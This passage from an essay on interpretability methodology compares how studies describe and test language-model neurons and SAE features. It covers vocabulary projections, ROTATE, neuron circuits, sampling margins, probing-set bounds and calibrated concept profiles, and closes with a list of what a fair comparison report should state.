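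The closest comparison is a small experiment on SAE features in an appendix by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They projected each feature's encoder and decoder directions onto the vocabulary and ran the input test on the resulting descriptions. With projection through the unembedding matrix, the decoder descriptions scored 27% and the encoder descriptions 14% for 64 features from Llama-3.1-8B. For 24 features from GPT-2 small, the scores were 29% and 25%. The intervals overlap in both cases, so the decoder's lead is uncertain.

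If the lead is real, the output direction gave better descriptions of the inputs than the direction that detects them. This makes some sense because a decoder direction approximates the pattern that the encoder detects. A neuron's output weights don't approximate the pattern that its input weights detect, so the same experiment on neurons could easily give the opposite result.

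## How comparisons are reported and what a fair report must state

Without a study that scores all three kinds of description on the same neurons, readers have to combine results from studies that differ in almost everything. This table compares five of these studies.

| | Oikarinen and Weng | Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Gerstner and Schütze | *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* | *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (ROTATE) |
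|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they describe | Coefficients of a fitted predictor | Output weights, effects of clamping, top activations | All three weight vectors | Encoder and decoder directions | Gate, linear input and output vectors |
| Basis | Named concepts | Vocabulary | None for the cosines, vocabulary for case studies | Vocabulary, next layer's attention | Vocabulary |
| Units and layers | ResNet-50 channels; MLP neurons in the last blocks of two vision transformers | 2,560 neurons from all 32 layers of one model; 9,600 SAE features | All neurons in 12 models | SAE features from all layers of three models, with 100 per tested layer for ablation | 100 neurons from each of four layers; 150 from three layers for whole descriptions |
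| Test | Correlation on held-out images; ablation score | Input test and output test | Size of cosines | Change in a token's score after ablation | Generated sentences, matching, head-to-head judging, channel removal |
| Chance level | 0 on both scores | 33.3% on outputs, not measured on inputs | Cosine of about 0.016 in OLMo-7B | 50% of matched pairs | 17–25% for sentences, 20% for matching, depends on ties in head-to-heads |
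| Uncertainty or robustness | Same ranking with a second scoring model | 95% margins of 1.2 to 1.9 points for neurons | No sampling error, since every neuron counts | Depth patterns under other thresholds | Channels from four random starts; spread of output ablations |
| Both sides tested? | Inputs only | Yes | Neither, apart from case studies | Outputs only | Channels on both, whole descriptions on inputs only |

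Only Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the same descriptions through both an input test and an output test. Studies differ in the vector, the basis, the units and the test all at once. If ROTATE wins on an input test in one study and VocabProj wins on an output test in another, we can't tell how much of either result comes from the choice of vector.

A researcher can check how much a result depends on an arbitrary choice. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* moved its pass thresholds from the median to various points between the 25th and 75th percentiles and compared the new depth patterns with the original ones. The rank correlation never fell below 0.95 for output projections but fell as low as 0.72 for input projections, in Gemma-2-2B, so the findings about where features recognize tokens are more sensitive to the threshold.

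### Measuring neurons in the wrong place

Some choices can reverse a result. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small set of units sufficient to produce a behavior. Many build circuits from SAE features because they believe a circuit of neurons would have to be far larger. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this belief rests partly on measuring neurons in the wrong place.

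Earlier comparisons treated each coordinate of the MLP layer's output as a unit. These coordinates aren't neurons, because each one mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the hidden neurons instead.

They tested both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Let m be the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average activation and computed

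faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no circuit) / (m of the full model − m with no circuit)

If the full model scores 5, the circuit alone scores 4.6, and the model with every unit averaged scores 1, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should give a ratio close to zero.

Averaged over four agreement tasks, **neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller when they were built from activations instead of MLP outputs.** SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, so Arora and colleagues also changed how they selected units. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages a unit's gradient over several points between two inputs, which took ten backward passes through the model. They replaced it with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons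 gave nearly perfect scores, and the gap with SAEs closed.

They also applied RelP to the SAEs, so a better method alone doesn't explain the neurons' advantage. RelP slightly improved results for SAEs trained on MLP outputs but didn't improve them for SAEs trained on the residual stream. Still, the four tasks test only one grammatical rule, and the main comparison uses a single family of SAEs.

A small circuit also needn't be easy to describe. In a case study on state capitals, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons for one question and picked out by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. One is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", which covers only when the neuron fires. Scaling its activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions. The 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL found no such effect for any single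 neuron, but the state capitals result shows that single neurons aren't always too weak for an output test.

### How many neurons, not how many examples

Suppose that one description beats another on 69% of 50 independent neurons. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 50) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 82%.

ROTATE's best win rate against MaxAct++ was also 69%, in one layer. That layer had 50 neurons if the developers divided their 150 evenly among three layers. However, the 69% is a share of comparisons, and each neuron contributed many of them, one for each activating input, which makes the margin of error harder to calculate.

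Let p be the overall win rate, and suppose that the win rates of individual neurons vary around it with a standard deviation of s. With n neurons and m comparisons per neuron, the variance of the overall win rate is

s²/n + (p(1 − p) − s²)/(nm)

Making more comparisons per neuron reduces only the second term. If s is 0.25, 50 neurons with 100 comparisons each give a margin of 7.0 points. Using 1,000 comparisons per neuron reduces the margin only to 6.9 points, while using 200 neurons with 100 comparisons each halves it.

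The margin of error is 1.3 points if all 5,000 comparisons are independent and 13 points if all of a neuron's comparisons go the same way. The real margin lies somewhere between, but estimating it requires each neuron's win rate, and *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* plots only the share won across all comparisons.

The win rate expected by chance isn't 50% either. The judge saw each pair of descriptions twice, in opposite orders, and a description won only if the judge chose it both times. A judge who flipped a coin would produce 25% wins, 25% losses and 50% ties. More generally, if a share t of comparisons are ties, two equally good descriptions should each win

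(1 − t)/2

of the time. So chance is at most 50%, and ties make ROTATE's 69% more impressive, not less. Even the bottom of its widest interval, 56%, is better than chance. But ROTATE's win rates of 63% to 69% across layers don't show that it works better in some layers than in others. With s at 0.25, the margin on the difference between two layers is about 10 points.

(A larger sample doesn't correct for bias, such as judging rules that favor descriptions with many themes.)

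The margins of error in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' neuron experiment are small because it covers 2,560 neurons, each counted once. They had only 80 neurons in a single layer, so a pass rate of 46% there would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

Separate margins of error are also a poor way to compare two methods that describe the same neurons, because the margin on the difference depends on how many neurons only one of the methods got right. VocabProj beat the concatenated ensemble by 1.2 points on the output test. If only one method was right on 20% of the neurons, the margin on that difference is 1.7 points and the lead could be luck. If the share was 5%, the margin is 0.9 points and the lead is probably real.

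### When a concept match generalizes

Sampling inputs causes errors too. Many methods choose a neuron's description from a fixed list of concepts by scoring how well each concept matches the neuron on a sample of inputs, called a *probing set*. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) proves a limit on how far these scores can be from those on the whole population of inputs.

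The simplest score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron fires and the concept is present, or neither. If the list has |C| concepts and the probing set has n inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's accuracy is within

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value. The proof applies a standard bound to each concept and adds up the chances of failure. In the worst case, the chosen concept scored r too high and the best concept scored r too low, so the chosen concept is at most 2r worse than the best one on the list.

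With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, 2r is 4.6 points. Extending the list to 20,000 concepts raises 2r only to 5.2 points.

Recall is much harder to estimate for rare concepts. It is the share of a concept's inputs on which the neuron fires, so only inputs that contain the concept count toward n. If one input in a thousand contains it, a probing set of 10,000 has about ten such inputs. Then r is 0.73, and we learn almost nothing about recall.

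Accuracy converged fastest in the paper's simulations, but it can hardly distinguish a rare concept from no concept at all. In one simulation, a concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, and the neuron fires on 90% of those inputs and 5% of inputs overall. The concept's accuracy is 95.08%, compared with 95% for a concept that never appears. The probing set would need about 33 million inputs for 2r to be smaller than that difference.

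The theorem also assumes that the probing set is a random sample from the population we care about, so it could not have predicted that the BERT neuron's top sentences would change with the corpus. And it requires a list of candidate descriptions fixed in advance, whereas a language model that writes a description after seeing the activations can write anything. Yan and colleagues have no formula for correlation, the usual score for such descriptions, but in their experiments the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

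### Resampling the probing set

To measure stability, Yan and colleagues resample the probing set many times with replacement, choose a concept for the neuron on each resample, and count how often each concept is chosen. They tried this with 100 resamples on two methods for vision models, NetDissect and CLIP-Dissect. NetDissect compares a neuron's activations with labeled regions of images, while CLIP-Dissect uses an image-and-text model to match neurons to words.

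| Model | How often the top concept won: CLIP-Dissect | How often the top concept won: NetDissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% |

NetDissect is more stable than the other method on two models and much less stable on the third, so testing only one model could have given the wrong idea of either method. Reporting a single label can also hide a lot of uncertainty. On ConvNeXt-Base, it took about seven NetDissect concepts on average to account for 90% of the resamples.

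Yan and colleagues go further and claim a guaranteed probability that the right concept is in the set of frequent winners. I'd treat these frequencies only as a measure of stability, because the proof assumes that the resamples are independent experiments. Suppose that one probing set in five favors the wrong concept. Across 100 fresh probing sets, the right concept would win about 80 times, so it would almost certainly be among the frequent winners. But if the one set we have favors the wrong concept, most of its 100 resamples may favor it too. The printed formula also seems to contain an error, because it gives a probability of zero to a set of concepts that covers all 100 resamples.

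### Calibrated concept profiles

Resampling can't show what results a different kind of text would have given. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tries to make the choice of text explicit by specifying the whole population of inputs in advance. The work is a single-author preprint about one code model, OpenCoder-1.5B, so it's best seen as a worked example of careful measurement.

Suppose we want to know which neurons respond to `for` loops in Python. Wilam generates three sets of prompts:

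- Set A contains `for` loops.
- Set B contains the word `for` in other roles, such as in a comment or a string.
- Set C contains ordinary code.

Everything else about a prompt, such as variable names, nesting and nearby statements, comes from a written list of options, each drawn as often as it appears in a set of 253,398 Python files. These options and their rates are the *declared distribution*.

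Set C gives each neuron's ordinary mean μ₀ and spread σ₀, measured separately for different kinds of token and positions in the prompt. Wilam converts every activation x into

z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀

and subtracts the average z on set B from the average on set A. If a neuron has an ordinary spread of 0.25 and averages 1.0 on loops and 0.5 on the other uses of `for`, its entry in the profile is 2. For a neuron with a spread of 10, the same difference would give only 0.05.

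This unit also removes the arbitrary scale of a gated neuron's activations, because rescaling w_in changes σ₀ and the activation by the same factor. The sign remains arbitrary. Wilam uses raw activations to measure the total size of a response, because σ₀ shrinks during training, but this brings the arbitrary scale back. The raw size fell over training for 148 of 169 constructs, and part of that fall could come from a changing balance between w_in and w_out.

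To measure noise, Wilam draws sets A and B twice and computes a profile from each draw. The distance between the two profiles is

d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is their cosine similarity. The median cosine is 0.986, which gives a distance of about 0.17. Wilam then expresses other differences as multiples of d. Reweighting the prompts to a different mix of options moved the profile by a median of 2.34 units, so the choice of population mattered more than the luck of the draw. However, both draws use the same eight basic code patterns per construct and vary only what surrounds them. The unit therefore understates the real noise, as Wilam acknowledges, and confidence intervals have to come from resampling the patterns.

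Before anyone reads a profile, it has to pass two null checks. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other splits a single set in half and compares the halves. Neither should produce much of a profile, and the real profile has to exceed the 95th percentile of what each produces. Wilam ran these checks on 31 of the 188 constructs, and all 31 exceeded the threshold at least sixfold.

The null checks rule out chance, but they can't show that a neuron responds to the construct itself, because any consistent difference between sets A and B would pass. For eight compound statements, including `for`, the sets also differ in which other statements appear nearby, by more than the design allows. Ablation gives better evidence. Wilam set the 5% of neurons with the largest entries to zero, and by the end of pretraining this hurt the model's predictions for 14 of 16 constructs more than removing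 random neurons did.

### What a report should state

A report that compares descriptions of neurons should state at least the following:

- **Where the researchers measured the neuron.** Using MLP outputs instead of activations made circuits of neurons look about 100 times larger.
- **How much evidence each candidate had.** ROTATE's whole descriptions drew on 2,500 token entries and on activating texts for each channel, while MaxAct+VocabProj had 100 token entries and 20 texts. Some of ROTATE's advantage may come from the extra material.
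- **What random and trivial candidates score.** In an untrained copy of OpenCoder with random weights, Wilam's two draws still gave profiles with a cosine of about 0.71. A reader who saw only the 0.98 for trained models might assume that untrained ones would score near zero.
- **Which models wrote the descriptions and which judged them.** Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ROTATE's final descriptions and Gemini 3 Flash judged them. The developers validated the judge, but related models may prefer the same phrasing. Repeating the comparison with a judge from another family would help, as Oikarinen and Weng did with their scoring model.
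- **Which activations the test covers.** ROTATE's "moderate" activations are still among a neuron's very strongest, and the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues ignores negative ones.
- **How many neurons the result rests on.** The report should also give the variation between neurons and the number of ties, since a win rate can't be interpreted without them.
- **How each description does on both the input test and the output test.** The two tests had different winners for the neurons of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, so a report with only one test would have hidden half of the result.
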